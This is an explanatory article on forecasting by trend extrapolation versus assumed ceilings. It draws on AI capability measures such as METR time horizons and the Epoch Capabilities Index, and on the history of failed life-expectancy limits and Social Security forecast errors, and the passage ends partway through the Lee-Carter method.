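# Trend extrapolation versus assumed ceilings in forecasting AI capabilities

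## What is the choice between extending a trend and assuming a ceiling?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a measured quantity by extending its past rate of change. Demographers use it to forecast how long people will live, and AI researchers use it to forecast what AI models will be able to do. The main alternative is to assume a ceiling, a level that the quantity will not pass or will approach ever more slowly. Any chart that has risen steadily for years allows both forecasts. One forecaster continues the line, and another bends it towards a limit to form an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve or sigmoid. Growth on this curve is almost exponential at first. After the inflection point, each step of growth is smaller than the last, and the curve eventually levels off.

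Forecasters who extend a trend and those who assume a ceiling accept the same data but disagree about the causes behind it. A driver is a cause that produces a trend, such as vaccination for life expectancy or computing power for AI. Extending the trend assumes that the present drivers will keep working at the same pace, or that others will take over as they fade. The forecaster doesn't have to name those other drivers. Assuming a ceiling requires both that a limit exists and that it is close enough to matter before the forecast's end date. The existence of a limit is easy to accept. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on AI forecasts, grants that no process can grow forever and treats the dispute as entirely about timing.

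### Three versions of the ceiling

Some people who expect a slowdown have a hard maximum in mind. *In search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) looked for an upper bound on human life expectancy by calculating how far death rates would have to fall for a population to reach a given figure. Others prefer a damped trend, which continues the past rate of change but shrinks it over time. They don't specify a maximum, but a damped trend often levels off towards one.

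A third group claims only that one driver of progress is about to run out. Astral Codex Ten gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers improved until they reached their limits, then jets replaced them and improved too. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last technology in the series reached its limits and nobody had the incentive to pay for another. A forecaster who expects progress to stop because one driver is nearly exhausted must therefore also argue that nothing will replace it.

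Made-up numbers show how far the versions differ. Suppose life expectancy is 80 years and has been rising by 0.25 years a year.

| Forecast | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line continued | 82.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Hard maximum of 85 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Damped trend, each gain 5% smaller than the last | 81.9 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| One driver, worth 0.15 a year, stops after year 10 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

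The hard maximum and the continued line give identical forecasts for twenty years, so no observation in that time could favour either. The damped trend departs from the line immediately, but the gap is still only about 0.2 years after five years. Its gains never total more than 4.75 years, so the forecaster has implicitly assumed a ceiling of 84.75. If a driver of the trend is exhausted, the forecast abruptly starts rising more slowly, but it has no ceiling.

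### Period, cohort and record life expectancy

Most people take "life expectancy" to mean cohort life expectancy, the average age at death of the people born in a given year. Demographers can calculate this only for cohorts that have died out, as *The cross-sectional average length of healthy life (HCAL)* explains. For current trends they use period life expectancy, the average age at which people would die if a single year's death rates for each age applied throughout their lives.

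Imagine a country where people die at exactly 20 or 80. In 2000, one person in five dies at 20, so period life expectancy is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68 years. By 2020, medicine has cut the risk at 20 to one in ten. People born in 2000 face that lower risk when they turn 20, so if nothing else changes, their cohort life expectancy is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 74 years. The period figure was calculated correctly, but it leaves out improvements that have yet to happen, so it is lower than the cohort figure while death rates are falling. It also fluctuates. *One generation apart*, a study of two Swedish birth cohorts, uses the example of Sweden in 2020, when period life expectancy fell substantially because the calculation treats a pandemic year's death rates as if they would last a lifetime.

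Record life expectancy, also called best-practice life expectancy, is the highest national (period) life expectancy in a given year. It is a better series than any one country's for judging whether life expectancy is nearing a limit, because a national curve can flatten while the record keeps rising. A country that starts far behind can copy what the leader already does, and may gain half a year of life expectancy annually. Once it has caught up, it can improve no faster than the leader, so its curve flattens even if the record is rising as fast as before. A leader can also stagnate for reasons of its own while another country overtakes it. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, attributed the apparent levelling-off in various countries to laggards catching up and leaders falling behind.

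The record shows that an actual population, with the hospitals and habits it had, reached a given level. It is less useful for predicting when a particular country will get there, and because it is the best of many results, one country's unusually good year can raise it slightly. AI forecasters make a similar selection when they fit trends only to frontier models, those that were the most capable when released.

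### Straight lines on two kinds of paper

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. The standard example is record life expectancy, which Oeppen and Vaupel found rose by about three months per year for 160 years. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so it is naturally measured by its doubling time. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year and roughly a thousandfold in ten doublings, which take a little under six years.

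On an ordinary chart such a curve soon leaves the page. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as that from 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. If a quantity starts at h₀ and has doubling time T, then after time t

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/T,

and the slope of the line is 1/T. Both fields therefore speak of a straight line, but extending it means adding three months a year in demography and multiplying by a constant in AI. A forecaster has to choose the scale before picking up the ruler. Someone who has seen 1, 2 and 4 in successive years will forecast 8 by repeating the last ratio and 6 by repeating the last gain.

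### The time horizon

Most of the AI forecasts discussed here use two measures. One, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first measured how long tasks take people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (the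 nth root of the product of n times), which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without successful timings, they estimated the length themselves.

AI models then attempted every task about eight times each. For each model the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which is the 50% time horizon because at t = h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. For example, with logarithms to base 2, a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6 should succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 12 minutes, five times shorter than its 50% horizon. That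 ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

In the last step, they plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They did not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the exponential growth is therefore a finding that the method does not force.

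The name "time horizon" is misleading. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to a model working alone for two hours, and models usually finish much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also differ between domains, and METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work.

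Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The slope of the trend is more certain, because a task set that is too easy raises the estimates for all models together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

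Equal steps on the logarithmic scale can differ in difficulty, however. Nguyen and Fithian, working with METR's later set of 228 tasks, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

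The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model capability that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out, uses nearly the same curve as the time horizon:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The fit estimates capabilities and difficulties together from the models' benchmark scores, much as examiners can rank pupils who sat different but overlapping papers. It doesn't involve timing humans. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

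Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and the highest score as of November 2026 was 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the index and an exponential in time horizons can describe the same progress. Using a single scale requires the strong assumption that one number sums up a model. Ho and colleagues found exceptions, such as Claude models that did better at coding and worse at a test with images than their overall capability implied.

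### Why a capped score must flatten

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so gains shrink near the top even when ability keeps rising at the same rate. Suppose ability rises in equal steps from −3 to 3 and a logistic formula converts it to a score. The score goes 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. The last step adds 7 points, while the two middle steps add 23 each. Epoch AI's figures for three mathematics benchmarks show this pattern in real models. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has much harder problems.

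| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3 (high) | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

A forecaster who used only GSM8K in 2023 would have had 8 percentage points left to record all later progress. A forecaster who used only FrontierMath would have seen almost no progress for years, because scores near 0% hide differences just as scores near 100% do. Demography has capped measures too, such as the share of newborns who survive to age 65, which must flatten as it nears 100% whatever happens to survival after 65.

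The index and the time horizon have no upper limit, but they rely on a finite set of tasks, so the measurements can reach a ceiling well before AI capabilities do. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use the title of their November update to add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

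### Scoring a forecast

Forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. If a demographer forecast a life expectancy of 80 years and the outcome was 83, the error is −3, with the minus sign showing that the forecast was too low. Bias is the average of the signed errors, so errors of −3 and +3 give a bias of zero even though both forecasts were wrong. Errors of −2, −3 and −4 give a bias of −3, which suggests that the method tends to forecast too low. For quantities that grow exponentially, a ratio is more informative than a difference. A forecast of 2 hours is two doublings too low if the outcome is 8 hours, which puts it almost 14 months behind at 207 days per doubling.

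The base period is the period of past data from which the forecaster takes the rate of change, and the choice of base period can matter as much as the choice between a line and a curve. In an exploratory analysis that excluded the shortest tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2025. Over three years, a time horizon would grow by a factor of about 39 at the slower rate and about 81 at the faster one.

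A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its forecasts with what followed. For example, a forecaster could test a method on the year 2020 by giving it only the figures up to 2000. But the forecaster already knows what happened, and can pick a method or a base period because it would have worked.

### What depends on the choice

Pension funds and governments pay for each extra year of life. A fund that budgets for 20 years of payments per pensioner and has to make 22 pays 10% more than it planned, and many of the contributors have retired by the time the error shows. Olshansky and colleagues gave the cost of social and medical programmes for the elderly as a reason for seeking an upper limit to longevity.

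Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of frontier AI models have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities. Safeguards take time to build, so a forecast that is too low leaves them unfinished when the model arrives. A forecast that is too high leads people to spend money and use up political patience on capabilities that are still years away. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for several possible timelines and to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own.

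## What happened to the limits that experts set on life expectancy?

Demographers and doctors have calculated upper limits to life expectancy for about a century. Life expectancy has since passed most of those limits, and it had passed one of them before its author published it.

### Four ceilings and the arithmetic behind them

In 1928, the American statistician Louis Dublin published a ceiling on life expectancy of 64.75 years, when the US figure was about 57. He worked from US life tables, which list the death rate at each age, judged how low each rate could ever go, and calculated the life expectancy of a population with all of those minimum rates. Oeppen and Vaupel had data for New Zealand, which Dublin lacked, and the 1921 life table for non-Māori women there gives a life expectancy of 65.93 years.

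New Zealand's low death rates were known as early as 1882, when the physician Alfred Newman told the Wellington Philosophical Society that the country was "yet the healthiest on the face of the globe", according to Auckland University Press' *The extraordinary story of life and death*. The country's figures leave out the Māori population, and Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, acknowledge doubts about their quality before 1930. But even without those figures, Dublin's ceiling fails. Meslé and Vallin (2016), in *Progression de l'espérance de vie*, screened out doubtful data more strictly and still found that Australian women had passed the ceiling by 1925.

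The French demographer Jean Bourgeois-Pichat based his limit on causes of death instead of ages. He separated causes that seemed to come from outside the body, such as infections and accidents, from those that seemed to come from ageing itself, and reasoned that society could in principle eliminate the outside causes. In 1952 he used Norwegian data to estimate how long women would live if only the deaths from ageing remained, and got 78.2 years. Icelandic women's life expectancy reached that level in 1975 and kept rising.

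Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* gives two reasons to distrust this method. First, it requires causes of death to be independent, so that a person saved from pneumonia is neither more nor less likely than anyone else to die of a stroke. Second, it requires a clean division between external and built-in causes, which doesn't exist. Death rates from external causes such as infections and accidents rise with age, presumably because weaker bodies succumb more easily, and death rates from the supposedly built-in causes vary a great deal between countries and decades.

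James Fries, a physician at Stanford, derived a ceiling from trend extrapolation. In *Aging, natural death, and the compression of morbidity* (1980), he put the "ideal average life span" at about 85 years. American life expectancy at birth had risen much faster than the average age at death of people who had already reached 65. If both trends continued, the two figures would meet around 2045 at about 85. Life expectancy at birth could not then rise above the other figure, because that would require a negative number of deaths before age 65.

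*Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* (Fries, Bruce and Chakravarty, 2011) repeated the calculation with newer figures. Between 1900 and 2007, life expectancy at birth rose by 0.27 years per year to 77.9, about four times as fast as the expected age at death of 65-year-olds. The gap between the two, roughly 5.6 years in 2007, was therefore closing by 0.2 years per year. At that pace, the two would meet in 2035, at 85.4.

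Life expectancy at birth can't overtake the figure for 65-year-olds, but that figure was rising too, and nothing in the calculation stops it from rising after the two lines meet. Wilmoth asked why the lines should run straight until they met and then go flat, when they could just as well converge along curves and never meet. The ceiling also depends on the choice of 65 as the comparison age. Fries and colleagues concede that using 45 or 55 can give a ceiling below what some populations have already achieved.

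The point where the lines meet also depends on the base period. With only the gains since 1980, they meet in 2083 at 89.8 years. The group raised its limit for the United States from 85 to 90 between 1980 and 2011, or by 0.16 years per year. American life expectancy rose at the same rate between 1980 and 2007, so it got no closer to the limit.

Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel calculated how low death rates would have to fall to reach various life expectancies, then judged which reductions were believable. In 1990 they concluded that life expectancy should not exceed about 85 years at birth, or 35 more years at age 50. Japanese women's life expectancy passed 35 more years at age 50 in 1996 and reached 85 years at birth in 2002.

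The total cut in death rates needed for a large gain in life expectancy can seem less plausible than it is. According to *Changing Concepts of Morbidity and Mortality in the Elderly Population*, an adult's risk of death doubles with about every eight years of age. If every adult death rate halved, people of 58 would face the risks that people of 50 faced before, and remaining life expectancy at 50 would rise by nearly eight years. Raising it by five years therefore requires a cut of about 35% (1 − 2^(−5/8)), and raising it by ten requires 58%. If death rates fall by 2% a year, the first five-year gain takes 21 years and the second takes another 21.

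Oeppen and Vaupel likewise write in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006) that when death rates in long-lived countries fall by N% a year, life expectancy rises by about N years per decade. Ronald Lee adds in the same volume that this relationship holds only once deaths at young ages have almost disappeared.

The table also includes two lesser-known ceilings that Meslé and Vallin report. Bernard Benjamin reused Bourgeois-Pichat's idea in 1982 with a better list of causes of death. Josianne Duchêne and Guillaume Wunsch assumed in 1990 that if people died only of old age, nearly all deaths would come between the ages of 85 and 95.

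| Ceiling | Level | First to reach or pass it | Years after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928 | 64.75 | Non-Māori women in New Zealand by 1921, or Australian women by 1925 | −7 or −3 |
| Bourgeois-Pichat, 1952 | 78.2 (women) | Icelandic women, 1975 | 23 |
| Fries, 1980 | 85 (US, both sexes) | Japanese women, 2002 | 22 |
| Benjamin, 1982 | 87.1 (women) | Japanese women roughly level, 2017 | about 35 |
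| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | 35 more years at age 50 | Japanese women, 1996 | 6 |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | 85 at birth | Japanese women, 2002 | 12 |
| Duchêne and Wunsch, 1990 | 91.4 | Nobody by 2017 | – |

### The record line

Oeppen and Vaupel compared such ceilings with record life expectancy for women. The series begins in 1840 with Swedish women, who lived a little more than 45 years on average, and ends with Japanese women at almost 85. Eight countries held the record over that period. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.243 years per year and accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the record (r² = 0.992). The men's record rose more slowly, by 0.222 years per year (r² = 0.980), and the gap between the sexes widened from two years to six.

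"Broken Limits to Life Expectancy" (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) reports that the ceilings published between 1928, when Dublin set his, and 1990, when one was set for remaining life expectancy at age 50, were broken on average five years after publication. Women's life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.243 years a year, or only 1.2 years in five. So a typical broken ceiling was barely above the record when it was published. Dublin's case suggests one reason. He used American figures to set a limit for everyone, although people in some other countries lived longer.

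Oeppen and Vaupel used the linear trend to make an argument that doesn't rely on anyone's past mistakes. If life expectancy were close to a maximum, gains in the record should be shrinking, but they weren't. Their central forecast was therefore that the long-term trend would continue, which would take the record to 100 in about six decades. They acknowledged that death rates might fall more slowly than before, or that medical research might make them fall faster.

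An r² of 0.992 is weaker evidence of a constant pace than it looks, because almost any series that climbs for 160 years fits a straight line well. If record life expectancy rose by 0.3 years annually for 80 years and by 0.2 years annually for the next 80, a single line through the whole period would still have an r² of 0.990, even though progress had slowed by a third. Demographers have since disputed how closely the actual record follows a straight line.

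The lack of a slowdown doesn't prove that no limit is near, either. Wilmoth had already pointed out that this inference relies on intuition, since death rates might or might not fall more slowly as they approach a minimum. But he also reported a separate test, by Väinö Kannisto and colleagues, that didn't need a long time series. If death rates were nearing a minimum, the countries with the lowest rates should have the least room left to improve and so improve most slowly.

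Kannisto's group compared death rates at ages 80 to 99 in 27 developed countries with how fast those rates fell in the 1970s and 1980s. If death rates were near a floor, the correlation would be strongly positive. It was −0.35 for women and −0.10 for men. Without Eastern Europe, it was 0.07 for women and 0.30 for men. The 0.30 for men is weak evidence for a floor.

### Present knowledge as a floor

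Dublin, Bourgeois-Pichat and Olshansky's group each took the lowest death rates they could imagine with existing methods and assumed that rates could not fall further. Fries did something similar less openly, by assuming that medicine could prevent early deaths but that people would still die of old age at much the same ages.

That assumption had some historical support. Before 1950, most of the gain in life expectancy came from lower death rates among the young, and death rates among the very old had hardly changed. Vaupel and colleagues give the example of 85-year-old Swedish women, whose risk of dying within a year fell only slightly before 1950, but then fell from about 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018. In Japan, a woman's remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from 13 years in 1950 to 22 around 2000. These gains came at ages where the earlier calculations had assumed little improvement.

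Vallin and Meslé (2008), in *Les plus faibles mortalités*, calculated an "ideal" life expectancy for each year from 1950, using the lowest death rates then on record. This ideal rose for fifty years, about as fast as the best life expectancy that any country actually achieved, so the lowest rates on record in a given year were not a floor. Among women, almost all advanced countries had reached or passed a given year's ideal 25 years later. Life expectancy calculated from today's lowest death rates is therefore a poor estimate of the limit, but a decent forecast of what rich countries will reach in a generation.

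When Olshansky, Carnes and Aline Désesquelles again defended a limit of 85 in 2001, this time as an average for men and women, their projection assumed that infant mortality wouldn't fall below 5 deaths per 1,000 births. Lee replied in *Predicting Human Longevity* (2001) that twelve countries already reported lower rates, including Iceland at 2.6. Dublin's limit had likewise already been passed in New Zealand. Lee acknowledged that the infant mortality floor made little difference to the total, because so few people in rich countries die before 30 that preventing all those deaths would barely raise life expectancy.

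### Did the ceilings fail, or did their conditions lapse?

The experts rarely said that their limits would never be passed. Dublin offered his figure "in the light of present knowledge and without intervention of radical innovations". Olshansky's group qualified its limit on life expectancy at age 50 with "unless major breakthroughs occur in controlling the fundamental rate of aging". In 1973 Tomas Frejka thought 77.5 years was the most likely limit, which life expectancy for Icelandic women passed within two years, but he also wrote that mortality "might even take a course absolutely different from what has been assumed".

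Dublin's limit of 64.75 years assumed no radical innovations, so an innovation that raised life expectancy above it would not prove him wrong. This defence fails for New Zealand and Australia, where women's life expectancy exceeded his limit with the medicine of the 1920s. It is stronger for the United States. *The Great Debate on the Outlook for Human Longevity* (Siegel, 2005) gives American life expectancy as 62.9 years in 1940 and 68.2 in 1950, so Americans passed Dublin's limit in the decade when sulfa drugs and antibiotics were transforming the treatment of infections. Those drugs could reasonably be called radical innovations.

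Olshansky's group set a much more specific condition, that life expectancy at age 50 would not exceed 35 years without a breakthrough in controlling the rate of ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996 without such a breakthrough, which counts as a refutation on the group's own terms. Nine years later, Siegel still described genetic work on slowing ageing as primitive and confined to very simple animals.

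Bourgeois-Pichat's limit is harder to judge. If his irreducible deaths were those that doctors in 1952 couldn't prevent, then better drugs and surgery changed the conditions his limit depended on. If he meant deaths that human biology makes unavoidable, Iceland showed that he had misclassified some of them.

The distinction may not matter much to people who have to use the forecast. A pension fund needs to know how long people will live if research continues. Lee made this point about the "unless" clauses, arguing that science had made regular progress against disease for a century, so it would be risky to stake the finances of Social Security, the US public pension system, on that progress stopping.

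Olshansky and Carnes, quoted in Discover's *Staying Alive*, said that no lifestyle change, drug or surgical technique "available today" could repeat the twentieth century's gains in life expectancy. They may well have been right, since Americans had gained almost 30 years. But the methods available in 1900 couldn't have produced those gains either.

### Who chose the list

Vaupel, who compiled other researchers' failed limits, took a side in the dispute himself. Siegel places him among the researchers who expected life expectancy in industrialised countries to reach 100 by 2060. Fries, Olshansky and Carnes thought it was unlikely to exceed 85 in the United States by then. Discover quotes Vaupel putting Olshansky in "a sorry saga of distinguished people". However, the evidence that the limits failed doesn't depend on Vaupel's word, because Meslé and Vallin, who reject the single straight line,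 give much the same account of limits that were soon exceeded.

The average of five years is more open to question, because Oeppen and Vaupel could average only over ceilings that had already been broken, which left out those that had held up best. Three of the ceilings in the table had been broken by the time they wrote, after about 7 years on average if New Zealand's figures stand. Adding the two ceilings of 85 raises the average to about 11 years. Adding Benjamin's would raise it again, and nobody can yet say how long the limit of 91.4 will last.

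The entries on the list also aren't all independent. In their 2006 version, Oeppen and Vaupel named five editions of the United Nations population projections among the sources that expected a limit, but these were revisions of one office's assumption and shouldn't be counted as five separate mistakes. They also discussed forecasts for particular groups and dates, which are different from claims about a limit on human life. For example, a 1947 estimate held that life expectancy for US-born white men could reach at most 72.1 years by 2000.

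Whether a limit has been passed also depends on the population it was meant for. A biological limit for humans is disproved as soon as one large population passes it, so record life expectancy is the right test for Bourgeois-Pichat. Fries, however, calculated 85 for American men and women together, and American life expectancy was still 77.9 in 2007. Japan as a whole did not pass 85 in 2002 either, and in 2004 life expectancy there was 85 for women and 78 for men. Fries's original ceiling had therefore held for a generation in the population he had in mind.

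In 2001, Olshansky's group restated its limit of 85 years for men and women together, which also can't be judged by the women's record. But the group's timetable for the United States was very sensitive to the choice of base period. Extending the improvements of 1985 to 1995, the group found that US life expectancy would not reach 85 until 2182. Lee moved the ten-year base period forward by three years and got 2052.

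The list leaves out forecasts that were too optimistic. Olshansky told Haycock, a reporter for BioWorld Today, that around 1990 some researchers had promised that death rates would fall much faster than before. Ten years later, his group found that death rates had fallen in Japan, France and the United States, but too slowly to produce the life expectancies those researchers had suggested. American life expectancy rose by only 1.1 years in the decade to 1995, less than half the pace of the record line.

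By 2017 life expectancy for Japanese women had passed 87 years. It was higher still for women in Hong Kong, which Vaupel and colleagues leave out because it isn't a country. The limit of 91.4 years was about four years above the Japanese figure. If the record kept rising by 0.243 years per year, it would reach the limit around 2035. At the rate Meslé and Vallin measure since 1960, two and a half months per year, it would reach it around 2038.

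## How wrong were official forecasts that assumed slower gains?

Government forecasters had to supply a life expectancy for every future year. Most assumed that death rates would keep falling, but more slowly, and they seldom stated a maximum as Dublin and Fries had done. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (Waldron 2005) describes a 2001 survey of European Union countries. The national forecasters all expected further gains, but smaller ones than in the 1970s and 1980s, because they believed each improvement in survival would be harder to achieve than the last.

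### Three ways of slowing a forecast

Some offices set a target life expectancy that experts agree is plausible for a distant year, then fill in the years between. If life expectancy is 78 and the target is 82 in 25 years, the forecast rises by 0.16 years annually, whatever the recent pace. According to Waldron, Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden relied mainly on targets, while the United Kingdom, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Spain combined them with extrapolation.

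Forecasters can also apply a damped trend to death rates, so that the rate of improvement slows over time. The UK's official projections do this. In the *2020-based population projections* from the Government Actuary's Department (GAD), the annual fall in death rates converges to 1.2% after 25 years for everyone under 90. If death rates are now falling by 2.4% a year and the forecaster lowers that to 1.2% in equal steps, death rates fall by 36% over the 25 years, compared with 45% if the annual fall stays at 2.4%. By the eight-year doubling rule for adult death rates, the damping lowers forecast life expectancy by roughly 1.8 years.

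A forecaster who projects each cause of death separately will project a slowdown in mortality gains even without assuming one. For example, a population might have only two causes of death, heart disease and cancer, which initially each kill 50 people per 10,000 a year. Deaths from heart disease fall by a constant 3% a year and deaths from cancer by a constant 0.5%.

| Year | Heart disease | Cancer | Total | Annual fall in the total |
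|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.75% |
| 25 | 23 | 44 | 67 | 1.37% |
| 50 | 11 | 39 | 50 | 1.05% |
| 75 | 5 | 34 | 39 | 0.82% |

Heart disease accounts for half of all deaths at the start and an eighth at the end, so its rapid decline affects the total less and less, and the total's rate of decline approaches that of cancer. A forecaster who ignored causes of death and extended the initial 1.75% annual decline would expect 27 deaths after 75 years instead of 39. If those rates held at every adult age, the difference would amount to about four and a half years of life.

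The arithmetic is correct that the total would slow down if the death rate from each cause kept changing at its own pace, but those paces have shifted. Siegel calls the fall in deaths from the major cardiovascular diseases in the 1970s and 1980s unanticipated and unprecedented. Before it began, a forecast by cause would have counted heart disease among the slow causes. A panel of outside experts that reviewed the Social Security forecasts in 2003 recommended projecting all causes together. According to Waldron, the panel pointed out that the rates for single causes had varied more than the rate for all causes combined, and that the usable American data on causes began only in 1979. Social Security's actuaries replied that they used the projections by cause as a guide and a check, and that they also considered other factors in setting the final figures.

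### The American record

The US Social Security system projects its finances 75 years ahead, so it must forecast how long people will live. Its Board of Trustees has published these forecasts for decades, and Waldron compared them with actual life expectancy at birth in 2000.

| Forecast made in | Error for men (years) | Error for women (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| 1966 | −3.7 | −3.0 |
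| 1974 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| 1980 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| 1985 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| 1990 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| 1995 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

The 1974 forecast of men's life expectancy, made 26 years ahead, was off by almost twice as much as the one made 48 years ahead, although forecasts usually improve as the target date approaches. The forecast for women went from 2.5 years too low in 1974 to 1.8 years too high in 1980. If the Trustees' only mistake had been too much caution about future medicine, their 1980 forecast for women should also have been too low.

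The base period explains most of this. American death rates fell in bursts during the twentieth century, as these figures for people aged 65 and over show.

| Period | Average annual fall, men | Average annual fall, women |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1936 | 0.20% | 0.31% |
| 1936–1954 | 1.18% | 1.77% |
| 1954–1968 | −0.35% | 0.72% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.49% | 2.05% |
| 1982–2000 | 0.72% | 0.15% |

Between 1954 and 1968, older men's death rates rose. Lee (2004), in *Quantifying Our Ignorance*, recalls that in the mid-1960s people widely believed US life expectancy had reached its natural upper limit. Forecasters who extended the trend from those years did not predict the rapid fall in death rates that followed. By 1980 that fall had lasted a decade, and the Trustees extended it just before the improvement among older women almost stopped. Men's rate of improvement only halved, and the forecasts for men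 stayed slightly too low.

Olshansky gave this explanation in 1988 and concluded that extrapolation itself was at fault. Wilmoth accepted much the same history but blamed the short base periods. The table supports Wilmoth's view, at least for forecasts several decades ahead. Over the whole century, the death rate at 65 and over fell by about 0.8% a year for both sexes combined, but the average for a single period ranged from 0.24% to 1.78%. A forecaster who used only the latest period could therefore start with a rate less than a third of the long-run average or more than twice that average.

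The actuaries did have a reason not to simply use the long-run average, though. They attributed the first fast period to antibiotics and better living standards, and the second to Medicare and Medicaid, which extended medical care to the old and the poor. These events can't happen again, so an average that includes them might overstate future gains. But a forecaster in 1960 could have said the same about antibiotics and would have missed the gains of the 1970s. The Trustees could have avoided that mistake without foreseeing Medicare, by allowing for some development of comparable size.

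By 2004 the Trustees were assuming that death rates at ages 65 and over would fall by 0.68% a year in the long run. That was slower than the century's average but faster than the 0.47% a year from 1982 to 2000, so whether the forecast assumed a slowdown depends on the base period.

*Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2015) compared the forecasts with outcomes up to 2010. Every Trustees' report from 1982 onwards underestimated men's life expectancy in 2010. After 2000, every forecast for women was also too low, probably in part because forecasters had by then seen two decades of slow gains for women. The 2010 report had to estimate that year's life expectancy, because final death data take three to four years to arrive, and its estimates were 0.6 years too low for men and 0.8 for women.

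The Trustees also published low-cost and high-cost scenarios as a range around each forecast. Of 29 ranges for men's remaining life expectancy at 65 in 2010, only one contained the true figure. Kashin and colleagues still found the forecasts roughly unbiased before 2000. In the mid-1980s the errors for men and women had opposite signs, so they roughly cancelled in the average.

### The Lee-Carter method

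In the late 1980s Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter developed a method that left much less to judgement. Its formula is

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) · k(t).

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t. The term a(x) describes how mortality varies with age on average, k(t) is a single index of mortality that changes from year to year, and b(x) sets how strongly the death rate at each age responds to that index. The forecaster works as follows:

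1. Take the logarithms of past death rates at every age and fit a, b and k to them.
2. Keep a and b fixed, and calculate the average yearly change in k over the base period.
3. Continue k at that average pace, with random yearly shocks that give a range around the forecast.
4. Convert the future values of k back into death rates, and the death rates into life expectancy.

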